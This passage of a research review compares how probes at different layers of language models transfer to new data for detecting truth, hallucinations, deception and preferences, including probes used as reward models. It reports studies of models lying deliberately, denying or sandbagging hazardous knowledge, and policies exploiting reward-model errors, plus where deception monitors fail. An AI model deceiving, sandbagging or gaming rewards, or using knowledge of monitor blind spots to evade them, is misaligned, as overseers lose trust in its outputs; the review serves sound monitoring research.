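The final layer was less stable across seeds. On SciQ, after training on other tasks, the final-layer probe scored −0.33 with the original seed but averaged −0.02 over five seeds, while the middle-layer probe went from 0.35 to 0.29. This shrinks the gap between them from 0.68 to 0.31. SciQ is one of the three datasets behind the −0.14 for Llama's final layer, and using the five-seed average for SciQ alone would raise that figure to about −0.04. In the leave-one-out setting, however, the gap on SciQ grows from 0.33 to 0.43. The middle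 layer still leads, but the most extreme numbers are probably due in part to an unlucky seed.

The middle-layer probe also kept its lead with more training data. After training on 7,200 examples from other tasks instead of 1,800, it scored 0.32 and the final-layer probe scored 0.09. With 3,600 examples the scores were 0.17 and 0.02, but the dip in the middle layer's score looks like noise. The grading method doesn't explain the lead, because the gap on Llama's short answers widened to 0.48 against −0.24 when GPT-5 judged the answers for evaluation.

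The evidence is thinner for linear probes, the kind that most studies of truth directions use. Stacey and colleagues tested linear probes only at the middle layer, so they could not compare them with linear probes at the final layer. Their results depended on how they fitted the probe. After training on other tasks, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent scored 0.26 averaged over both models, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.25, while one fitted with the exact least-squares formula scored 0.05. The exact formula may have overfitted because there were fewer examples than weights.

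### A simple baseline beats the probes

Maximum sequence probability (MSP) is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. It needs no probe or labels, so its score doesn't depend on any training set. On short answers, MSP has a PRR of 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. Llama's middle-layer probe scores higher than MSP in-distribution (0.63) but lower in every shifted setting. Gemma's middle-layer probe scores lower than MSP even in-distribution.

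In ProbeDrift's main comparison, only one supervised method beat MSP on short answers under any shift. This method was a hybrid that itself uses MSP, and it won in only one setting, by 0.02 (0.59 for Llama, leave-one-out).

Stacey and colleagues then built their own hybrid, which measures how far an example's activation lies from the training activations. It combines the probe with MSP for nearby examples and uses MSP alone for distant ones. On Llama's short answers, it scored 0.66 in-distribution and 0.61 leave-one-out. In the three remaining settings it scored 0.57, the same as MSP, so the probe added nothing to the score there.

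Probes can still be useful when a model lies on purpose. MSP measures how likely the model was to produce its answer, and a model can give a deliberate lie high probability, so MSP would be unreliable on Bob's questions. But for ordinary mistakes on short questions, a middle-layer probe that transfers at 0.35 adds little to MSP, which comes from probabilities the model already computes when it answers.

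All the methods do worse on long answers. Llama's middle-layer probe scored 0.32 in-distribution and between 0.03 and 0.12 in the shifted settings. The final-layer probe scored 0.20 in-distribution and between 0.00 and 0.05 in the shifted settings, and MSP was at chance throughout. Both probes transfer too little here for the choice of layer to matter much.

Part of the problem is the grading, because automatic scorers handle two-word answers more reliably than paragraphs. When GPT-5 graded the PubmedQA answers for both training and evaluation, the middle-layer probe reached 0.69 in-distribution, 0.31 leave-one-out and 0.46 after training on other tasks. The test covered only this dataset and the middle layer, so it is unknown whether the final-layer probe would also have recovered.

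### Several shifts at once

The five settings are meant to run from near to far, but the scores don't fall steadily in that order. When tested on question answering, Llama's middle-layer probe scored lower after training on one question-answering dataset (0.26) than on three summarisation datasets (0.35). On CoQA the gap was larger, 0.03 against 0.33. Three datasets are more varied than one, and that variety may matter more than training on the same task as the test.

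Stacey and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their settings mix several changes that are hard to separate. A new task usually brings a new domain and a new level of difficulty, and answer length changes with the dataset. Averaging over datasets reduces the effect of any one dataset's quirks but doesn't separate the causes. The results therefore support probing the middle layers when several things change at once, but they don't show which change hurts the final layer.

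This question is also hard to settle by combining results from different papers. Among the papers Stacey and colleagues surveyed, no two tested transfer on the same combination of datasets, and 54% examined only one type of shift.

### Small shifts, where nearly any layer works

The choice of layer can matter very little when only the subject of the facts changes. *Rift* (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to detect lies about one kind of fact, then tested it on lies about another. At 70% depth, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all six train-test pairings of three domains. When it was trained on geography and tested on science, AUROC was lowest at the last layer but at least 0.965 at every layer, which leaves little room for one layer to beat another.

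*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similar results for mathematics. Linear probes trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, had an AUROC close to 1 on MATH500, a different set of maths problems, at most depths of four reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Probes on lower layers were also poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched the true frequencies badly, and calibration improved in the middle layers. Calibration matters for a monitor with a fixed cut-off.

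A change in the data that seems small to a person can still make a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain factual statements. The probes were nearly perfect on these statements from layer 4, but at layers 4 to 10 they tended to score false negated statements above true ones. They recovered only in the middle layers.

Studies that sweep layers on a single dataset don't help distinguish these cases. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compared five depths for probes that predict a hallucination (a fabricated or wrong answer) before the model starts writing. Intermediate layers were consistently among the best, though the top layer varied by model and task. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), layers near the best one scored almost as well in cross-validation. ProbeDrift found that near-ties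 like these on source data are uninformative.

### Large shifts, where the middle layers fail too

Some published failures of transfer may come from probing the final layer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for answer correctness transfer between factual-recall datasets but mostly fail between other tasks, and that the directions learned on different tasks are nearly at right angles. The main experiments probe the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 28. Given ProbeDrift's results, one would expect transfer to be worst at that layer, so the paper may understate how well probes on other layers transfer.

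In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the activation at the end of a question, before the model answers, to predict whether the answer would be right. For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they picked the layer that did best on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Scores were low in early layers and levelled off around the midpoint, and the best layer was usually in the second half of the model.

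At that layer, difference-in-means probes trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K word problems. Training on more TriviaQA examples didn't help. Probes trained directly on the other datasets did reasonably well, so the layers contained usable information that the TriviaQA direction did not capture.

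Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, show that a good middle-layer score can be misleading. They trained detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with human labels for hallucinations. Their best logistic regression on Llama-2-7B used layer 15 of 32. Its AUROC fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

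Much of the 0.795 score had little to do with detecting hallucinations. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data. In the structured-data task, 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about half in the other two. A rule that flags every answer from that task and nothing else scores 0.712, while the logistic regression scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks. The layer that scores best on the mixed dataset may therefore be the one that best identifies the type of prompt, and there is no reason to expect that to carry over to SQuAD.

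In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) come closer to a fair test of layer choice across datasets. They trained a logistic regression at every layer of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 20 pairs of training and test sets drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three groups of Wikidata facts. Their strategies for choosing a layer included always taking the last one and taking the one that scored best on held-out source examples.

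Suresh and colleagues report only how much their own method, which reads all the layers together, gains over each strategy. The differences between those gains imply that the source-chosen layer beat the last layer by roughly 3 to 4% in four of the models and did about half a percent worse in Alpaca-7B. Choosing the layer therefore helped only modestly, and transfer was sometimes very poor. In Llama-7B, even the all-layer probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 on TriviaQA to 0.57 on matching cities to countries.

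The clearest evidence against a dependable middle-layer advantage comes from probes for language proficiency. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a language learner's proficiency from the activations of seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for search and comparison. They used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) upwards, and trained five types of probe, linear and non-linear, at every fifth layer.

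They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its size, so mistaking an A1 text for B2, three levels up, counts nine times as much as mistaking it for A2.

The probes averaged 0.587 when the test texts came from the same mixture of collections as the training texts, and 0.379 when Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan left one whole collection out of training and tested on it. They report the loss as 37.9%, though the two averages give about 35%. A crude baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

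In-distribution, the middle layers of the larger models gave the best predictions, but they no longer stood out on the left-out collections. There, the scores varied irregularly from layer to layer, as did the ranking of models and probe types. Linear probes on Qwen3-4B did consistently decline in the later layers, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found no linear pattern that generalized after layer 25, so late layers were still a bad choice. Even the best layer of the best combination of model and probe reached only 0.520.

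A likely reason is that the training labels were tied to the collection each essay came from. Each collection has its own language, essay topics, mix of levels and grading method, so a probe can predict the grade partly by recognising the collection. The middle layers represent topic and language well, which can make this shortcut easier to learn. The models and the task are very different from those used for truth probes, but the shortcut resembles the one in RAGTruth.

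Deception probes give a similarly mixed result. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared activations at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, expecting the deeper ones to work better. They trained on labelled honest and deceptive responses and tested on four different kinds of lie. The logistic-regression probes had these AUROCs:

| Test set | 20% depth | 66% depth |
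| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| The model hides that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The model denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper probe did better on the first two sets, but on the third it mostly reversed the ranking, where the shallower probe had found a weak signal. On the fourth, the ranking was almost fully reversed at both depths. Separate probes trained within each set, on the model's activations after a follow-up question about its honesty, scored between 0.75 and 1.00 at the two depths. The lies were therefore detectable, but the direction learned from other lies was the wrong one. The two depths were 20%, which is early in the model, and 66%, which is at the upper edge of the middle third. A probe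 halfway up could have done better or worse on any of the four sets.

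## What is known about layer choice when a probe serves as a reward model?

Researchers have measured very little directly about how layer choice affects transfer when a probe serves as a reward model. Several groups have built reward models from probes, and some have compared layers, but nearly all of those compared layers on data like the training data and measured transfer at a single layer.

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers use the scores to train a model by reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several responses. Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses in which a person or a stronger model has marked the better one. As with truth probes, transfer matters because people can reliably compare two grocery lists but not two proposals for solving an open research problem.

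### How a probe scores two responses

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, describe the standard construction. They removed the final step of a language model, which scores possible next tokens, and put in its place a linear layer that turns the last activation into one number, the reward $r$. The probability that response A is better than response B is then

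$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5, for example, A is better with a probability of 0.82. An ordinary reward model computes the reward from the last layer, and training usually adjusts the rest of the network as well.

A probe leaves the network fixed and can read any layer $l$, with $r = w \cdot h_l$. Because this score is linear, the difference between two rewards is

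$$r_A - r_B = w \cdot (h_{l,A} - h_{l,B})$$

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe at every layer on the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected responses. The subtraction cancels whatever the shared prompt adds equally to both activations, as in a contrast pair. Each pair of responses is used twice, once as preferred minus rejected with label 1 and once with the sign flipped and label 0.

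Training on differences may gain little over training on single responses. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) compared the two on 8,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. Probes trained on differences picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs and probes trained on single responses in 60.8%, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Scores near 61% are better than they look, because human annotators agree with one another on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*).

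Probes are attractive as reward models because they can judge answers quickly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to reward a 4B model for science answers that met a list of criteria. The 4B model's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts as text, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. The confidence intervals for the two final scores overlap, so the time saving is better established than the higher score.

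### The 69 shifts of GENIES

GENIES is an early and unusually broad test of how reward models transfer. Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of source and target datasets and tested LLaMA models of up to 30 billion parameters on them. Some pairs shift from easy to hard puzzles, or from Python problems to US history. Others keep the skill and change the context, for example from answering maths questions to writing a fictional character who is good at maths. Others test for particular failures, such as preferring replies that flatter the user. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often wrongly preferred the disobedient reply when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying it.

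The main score, differential elicitation, compares the target accuracy $S$ of a model trained on source data with a baseline $Z$ that needs no training and simply picks the reply the language model finds more probable. It divides the gain by $T$, the accuracy reachable with target labels:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

A LLaMA-30B reward model trained on code scored 0.588 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Dividing its gain over the baseline score of 0.407 by the reachable accuracy of 0.939 gives a differential elicitation of 0.19.

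Clymer and colleagues picked 15 hard shifts for their leaderboard. Mass mean shift, a difference-in-means probe on the outputs of attention heads, did best, averaging 12%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights, averaged 4%. A method that reached $T$ on every shift would have scored 48%. Mass mean shift was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

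Much of mass mean shift's lead over LoRA also comes from one shift, in which the better reply is always the shorter one in the source data and the longer one in the target data. LoRA scored 0.00 on this shift, picking the worse reply nearly every time, while mass mean shift scored 0.63, a little better than the 0.52 from guessing. The published scores for the individual shifts average 14.5% for mass mean shift and 8% for LoRA, somewhat above the headline figures. Without the length shift, the averages are 11% and 9%.

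### Which layers the GENIES methods read

None of the methods in GENIES reads one chosen layer of the residual stream, the usual set-up for a truth probe. For mass mean shift, Clymer and colleagues trained a logistic classifier on each attention head's output at the last token and kept the 48 heads with the highest accuracy on the source data. They scored each example by averaging its similarities to the 48 learned directions. Contrastive representation arithmetic (CRA) uses 48 heads selected in the same way but takes its directions from contrast pairs. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) computes a difference in means from the activations of whole layers and keeps the top 16 layers, out of 60 in LLaMA-30B. For contrast-consistent search, Clymer and colleagues used existing code and named no layer.

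| Method | What it reads | In-distribution accuracy | Main score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass mean shift | 48 attention heads | 0.86 | 12% |
| CRA | 48 attention heads | 0.85 | 9% |
| LAT, first prompt | 16 layers | 0.84 | 9% |
| LAT, second prompt | 16 layers | 0.80 | 4% |
| Contrast-consistent search | no layer named | 0.53 | 4% |
| LoRA | last layer | 0.94 | 4% |

Clymer and colleagues report neither the locations of the selected heads and layers nor a layer sweep. Mass mean shift's lead over LoRA does not show that earlier layers work better than the last one, because the two methods also differ in other ways. LoRA changes the network, and it fits its weights by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. Either of these differences could explain the gap.

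*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) presents a more recent method for image-and-text models. It also selects attention heads instead of a layer, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence on layer choice.

### The probes in the easy-to-hard study

Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes that work much like a reward model. The probe scores each option of a multiple-choice question and predicts the one with the highest score. For Llama-2-70B, the probe takes as input the activations at the last answer token from the middle and last layers, joined into one vector of 16,384 numbers. A strong penalty on the weights kept the fit stable with only 160 training examples.

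Hase and colleagues chose the layers in tuning experiments on one dataset, ARC, with the smaller Llama-2-13B, where they preferred the joined vector to either layer alone. They did not repeat the comparison on the 70B model or test which layer transferred better from easy to hard questions. The probe can put its weight on either half of the vector, so its results don't show the separate effect of each layer.

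These are the accuracies of Llama-2-70B when both training and test examples came from the full range of difficulty:

| Dataset | No examples | 160 examples, linear probe | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 85.9% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| MMLU, science and maths | 48.3% | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 68.8% | 70.0% |

The probe scored 4 to 6 points higher than the untrained model but lower than the model prompted with a few examples. The study's best-known figures for easy-to-hard transfer come from few-example prompting, not from probes.

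Hase and colleagues tested when probes do better on hard questions after training on easy data rather than hard data. Assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, probes trained on easy questions did better more often than not for the same budget. On MMLU, training on easy data also gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These results depend on the assumed cost or error rate, and they cover only a change in difficulty between training and test data.

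Later results on transfer between difficulty levels are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* ranks the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of language models did on them, instead of by human measures such as school grade. It finds that transfer is often limited, whether the training data are easy or hard.

### Does in-distribution accuracy predict transfer after all?

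Clymer and colleagues observe that in-distribution accuracy and transfer match almost one to one among methods that read internal representations. Mallen and colleagues found that the in-distribution scores of supervised probes predicted transfer poorly in the quirky models. These findings can both be right because they come from different comparisons.

GENIES compares methods that each select their heads or layers by source accuracy, so it never varies depth separately from the method. The methods differ in how well they extract the relevant signal, and one that extracts it badly will do badly on every dataset. A layer sweep keeps the method fixed and changes the depth. In the quirky models, the supervised probes' scores on the source data were too similar across layers to tell the layers apart.

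The GENIES match is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on five rows of the table and one of them doesn't fit. Contrast-consistent search has an accuracy of 0.53 but the same main score as LAT with the second prompt, while the other four rows have accuracies between 0.80 and 0.86. LoRA, which Clymer and colleagues set apart from these methods, has the highest accuracy of all but transfers no better than the weakest of them.

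Clymer and colleagues describe the accuracy column as in-distribution accuracy averaged across the *target* datasets, so it seems to show how well each method does when it trains on target labels. The untrained baseline supports this reading, since it scores 0.55 in that column but averages 0.67 or more on the source datasets. Someone without target labels could not compute this accuracy, and so could not use the match to pick a probe.

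### Layer sweeps on preferences

More recent studies compare probes across layers, though mostly on a single dataset. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) trained a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell correct from incorrect reasoning on maths problems. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer, so the result gives no reason to prefer one layer to another.

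Xie and colleagues published the scores for all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Their probe decides whether a response satisfies one criterion, and they measured agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" and is 1 for perfect agreement. A selection of layers shows the shape:

| Layer | 1 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
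| Data used to choose the layer | 0.726 | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.836 | 0.832 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.817 |
| Held-out data | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.833 |

The main probe uses layer 16, at 57% of the model's depth. From there to the last layer, held-out scores stay between 0.828 and 0.841, a range narrower than the main probe's confidence interval (0.819 to 0.851), so the last layer does about as well as the middle in-distribution. In ProbeDrift, scores for answer correctness were similarly flat on the source data, but transfer got worse in the late layers. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about which of these layers would work well on new data.

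Xie and colleagues tested transfer between domains, with one score for each pairing. A probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, against 0.782 for a probe trained on medical criteria. A probe trained on medical criteria scored 0.702 on science ones, against 0.754 for a probe trained on science criteria. They also kept the probe fixed and added responses from two other models to the test set, which lowered its score from 0.835 to 0.741. That set still included the original responses, so the drop on the new ones alone was probably larger.

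Galatolo and Beloucif give the most explicit advice on depth, recommending layers $L/2$ to $2L/3$ for a model with $L$ layers. They trained linear probes at each layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found that held-out accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. In their main experiments, they trained a probe on three layers around the middle using 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more for training the model.

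The recommendation is based on accuracy within each dataset. Stacey and colleagues' sweep provides some outside support. The recommended layers for Llama-3.1-8B are 16 to 21, and layers 16 and 20 transferred best in the sweep, though for answer correctness instead of preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif also found that the dataset had the largest effect on accuracy. Their probes exceeded 75% on the preference dataset Nectar but levelled off around 60% on HH-RLHF.

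*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) tests transfer widely but reports only one score per pair of datasets. Each probe was trained on Llama 3.1 70B activations from one of six datasets and tested on the other five. Unsupervised probes reached F1 scores of 0.95 or more in several cases, and their directions were similar across datasets apart from the sign. Supervised probes also transferred fairly well, although their directions were mostly unrelated across datasets.

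### A probe that follows the persona

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring transfer by layer. It trained a linear probe on Gemma-3-27B to predict how much the model valued each task, as inferred from its choices between pairs of tasks. The probe's predictions correlated with these values at 0.867 on held-out tasks and 0.834 on topics missing from the training data. Generalisation peaked at layer 32 of 62, about halfway through the model.

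The layer where a probe reads best may not be the one that most affects the model's behaviour. When Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations to change the model's choices, the effect peaked earlier, at layer 23. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) similarly traces the effect of preference training in one small model to layer 8 of layers 0 to 15. These experiments don't measure how well a probe transfers from each layer.

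Even at the best layer, the probe's scores depended on the model's persona. Under the default assistant persona, it scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, it scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. This is a success for a study of preferences, since the probe tracks what the current persona prefers, but it would be a serious fault in a reward model, whose standard should stay the same whatever role the model is playing. The middle-layer truth probes in the quirky models still mostly tracked truth when the speaker changed, but that result may not carry over to preferences.

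### Rewards in a training loop

Reinforcement learning adds another distribution shift, because the model being trained changes its responses in whatever way raises the reward. Clymer and colleagues point out that the reward model must therefore generalise well in the worst case, not only on average, or the trained model may learn to exploit its errors. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using probes as rewards on open-ended tasks, such as reducing hallucinations, where worst-case generalisation would matter.

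In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, probes that were more accurate on a fixed set of responses were worse reward models. Probes on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters had macro-F1 scores of 0.835, 0.851 and 0.864, but the models trained on their rewards scored 0.643, 0.588 and 0.506. In a sample of training data, the 8B probe gave nearly the same high reward to all four responses to each prompt, which left the training algorithm almost nothing to learn from. Probes at different layers could also have equal accuracy but different spreads of reward. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compared reward models by size and not by layer.

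## Does the best layer depend on what the probe has to detect?

The best layer depends heavily on what the probe has to detect. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on each of nine tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their linear probes separated true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32 onwards, but at layer 12 the probe for whether a simple sum is correct still had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

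### From single facts to three-step sums

Each task is a set of true and false statements. Six of the tasks use the same facts about which country a city is in. The harder ones take more operations to check, but they don't need rarer knowledge.

| Task | Example of a true statement | Where truth becomes readable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle layers |
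| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | late layers |
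| Counting two countries over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Spain and 1 in Greece: Madrid, Paris, Athens, Seville, Beijing, Boston. | late layers |
| Arithmetic, one to three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. | late layers |

The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the final full stop. The false sums are within 10 of the right answer, so the probe can't succeed by detecting absurd results.

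The two-city counting task behaves like the simple facts, probably because the model can check whether both cities are in the named country without counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the best AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to roughly 0.8, and lists of four and five cities lowered it only slightly further. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from having to count, and much less from the length of the list.

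Evidence from the model's predictions supports the same conclusion. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) converts activations at intermediate layers into next-token predictions and finds that the model completes easy parts of a task in earlier layers than hard ones. On multiple-choice questions, the valid option letters rank highest in early layers, and the model chooses among them in later layers.

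Evidence from other models is weaker. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict, before the model answers, whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree. They recorded the first depth at which probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth tested. This depth averaged 7% of the way through the model for factual questions and 28% for maths.

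This may not be the same pattern, because in 9 of the 11 factual cases a classifier that only counted the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth. The early signal may reflect only the wording. Harder maths problems also did not have later onsets. Onsets were 30% to 60% for grade-school problems and 5% to 15% for the hardest competition problems. Ghosh and colleagues also designed this fine-grained sweep after seeing the results of a coarser one they had planned in advance, which supported the difference only marginally.

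### A probe that learns truth and polarity together

Poulis and colleagues measured an AUROC close to 0 on negated facts at layers 4 to 10, so the reversed ranking described above is almost complete there. A high score on plain facts at layer 4 therefore doesn't mean that a probe has found truth.

The four kinds of statement show how this can happen:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
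| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |

The last two columns agree for plain statements and are opposite for negated ones, so a probe trained only on plain statements can use either. Marks and Tegmark suggested this explanation in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they called the rival feature "close association". The probabilities LLaMA-2-70B gives to text show the same pattern, correlating with truth at +0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

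Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into geometry. They describe two directions: a general truth direction $t_G$, along which true and false statements separate whether or not they contain "not", and a polarity direction $t_P$, along which the separation flips with the "not". Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

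$$h = \tau\, g\, t_G + \tau\, p\, q\, t_P$$

where $g$ and $q$ measure how strongly the layer carries each component. The product $\tau p$ is +1 exactly when the city and country belong together, as the table above shows.

Now train a difference-in-means probe on plain statements, where $p = 1$. Its direction is proportional to $g\,t_G + q\,t_P$, a mixture of the two. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the scores are proportional to

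$$\text{plain: } \tau(g^2 + q^2) \qquad\qquad \text{negated: } \tau(g^2 - q^2)$$

The two components always have the same sign on plain statements, so the probe appears excellent whatever their proportions. On negated statements they have opposite signs, and the sign of the probe's output depends on which component is larger.

Poulis and colleagues measured the two strengths layer by layer, as shares of the variance in the activations that is related to truth. These shares correspond to $g^2$ and $q^2$:

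| Layer | General direction | Polarity direction | Sign of a plain-fact probe on negated facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | undecided |
| 16 | larger | smaller and falling | correct |

The last column follows from the formula and matches the sweep, in which the probes are reversed up to layer 10 and transfer well from the middle layers on. The formula is a simplification, because the real probes use logistic regression and the two directions may not be at right angles.

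Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions separating true from false statements about cities are opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, roughly perpendicular by layer 12 of 40, and aligned in later layers.

However, the middle of the model is not always deep enough. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction on plain statements at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, halfway up the model, because that layer did best on plain statements. Most people without target labels would choose a layer the same way. The direction's AUROC was 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones. At the same layer, a general direction built from both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

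### What the crossover means for studies of a single layer

Bürger and colleagues analyzed Llama-3-8B at layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong. Judging by the sweep, their two-dimensional picture of truth is accurate for that layer, but the relative strength of the directions changes across layers. If they had looked only at layer 7, they would have concluded that polarity dominates, and they might hardly have noticed it in the later middle layers.

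The method in *Truth is Universal* is still useful in practice. It trains on plain and negated statements together so that it can tell the two directions apart. *Truth is Universal* reports that the method detected lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy (±2), against 79% (±8) for logistic regression. These scenarios differ greatly from the simple statements used in training. A builder with labelled negations can therefore safely use an earlier layer, but one with only plain statements has to rely on the layer's depth to separate truth from polarity.

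The crossover may also explain a disagreement about models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, a low threshold. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from zero), the probes succeeded on four of the six topics. Bao and colleagues took such failures as a sign that weaker models have no consistent truth direction.

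But we would also expect a mixture of successes and failures near the layer where the two components balance, because small differences between topics could determine whether a probe transfers. A probe four or five layers further up might have succeeded on all six topics. Bao and colleagues tested transfer at only one layer per model, the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. They may still be right about Llama-2-7B, where the probes failed on every topic, but only measuring transfer across layers could rule out the choice of layer as the cause.

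Poulis and colleagues computed the same separation measure for their own tasks, and it peaked at different layers depending on the task. A layer chosen by this measure on one task therefore isn't the right layer for another.

### Counting and longer sums, where deeper layers don't help

Probing at a later layer fixes transfer to negation but not to counting. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on two-city counting had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counting, while a probe trained on five-city counting reached 0.82. The activations at that layer therefore contain usable information about the five-city answer, but the two-city probe misses nearly all of it. Poulis and colleagues repeated the comparison between tasks at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth, and transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low at all four.

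The two-city task may not have trained the probe to detect the outcome of a count. If the model solves the task by checking two facts, the probe learned to detect whether a combination of facts is true. The comparison then shows that truth about facts and truth about counts lie along different directions, rather than that a direction for counting breaks down as lists get longer.

The sums give a cleaner test because the model has to calculate even the easiest one. Here too, a probe trained on one-operation sums did much worse on two operations and worse again on three. A probe trained on two operations still scored below 0.65 on three.

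Transfer in the opposite direction worked surprisingly well. At layer 25, the probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on single facts, negations and conjunctions. Plain factual statements share a strong and stable truth direction by that layer, so a direction learned on another task may only need to overlap with it somewhat. The truth direction there accounts for 17% of the variance in the activations for single facts and 29% for conjunctions, but only about 1% for one-operation sums and five-city counting. A probe can still detect truth when this share is small, as the one trained on one-operation sums does on its own task, but there is much more unrelated variation that can disturb a direction learned on another task.

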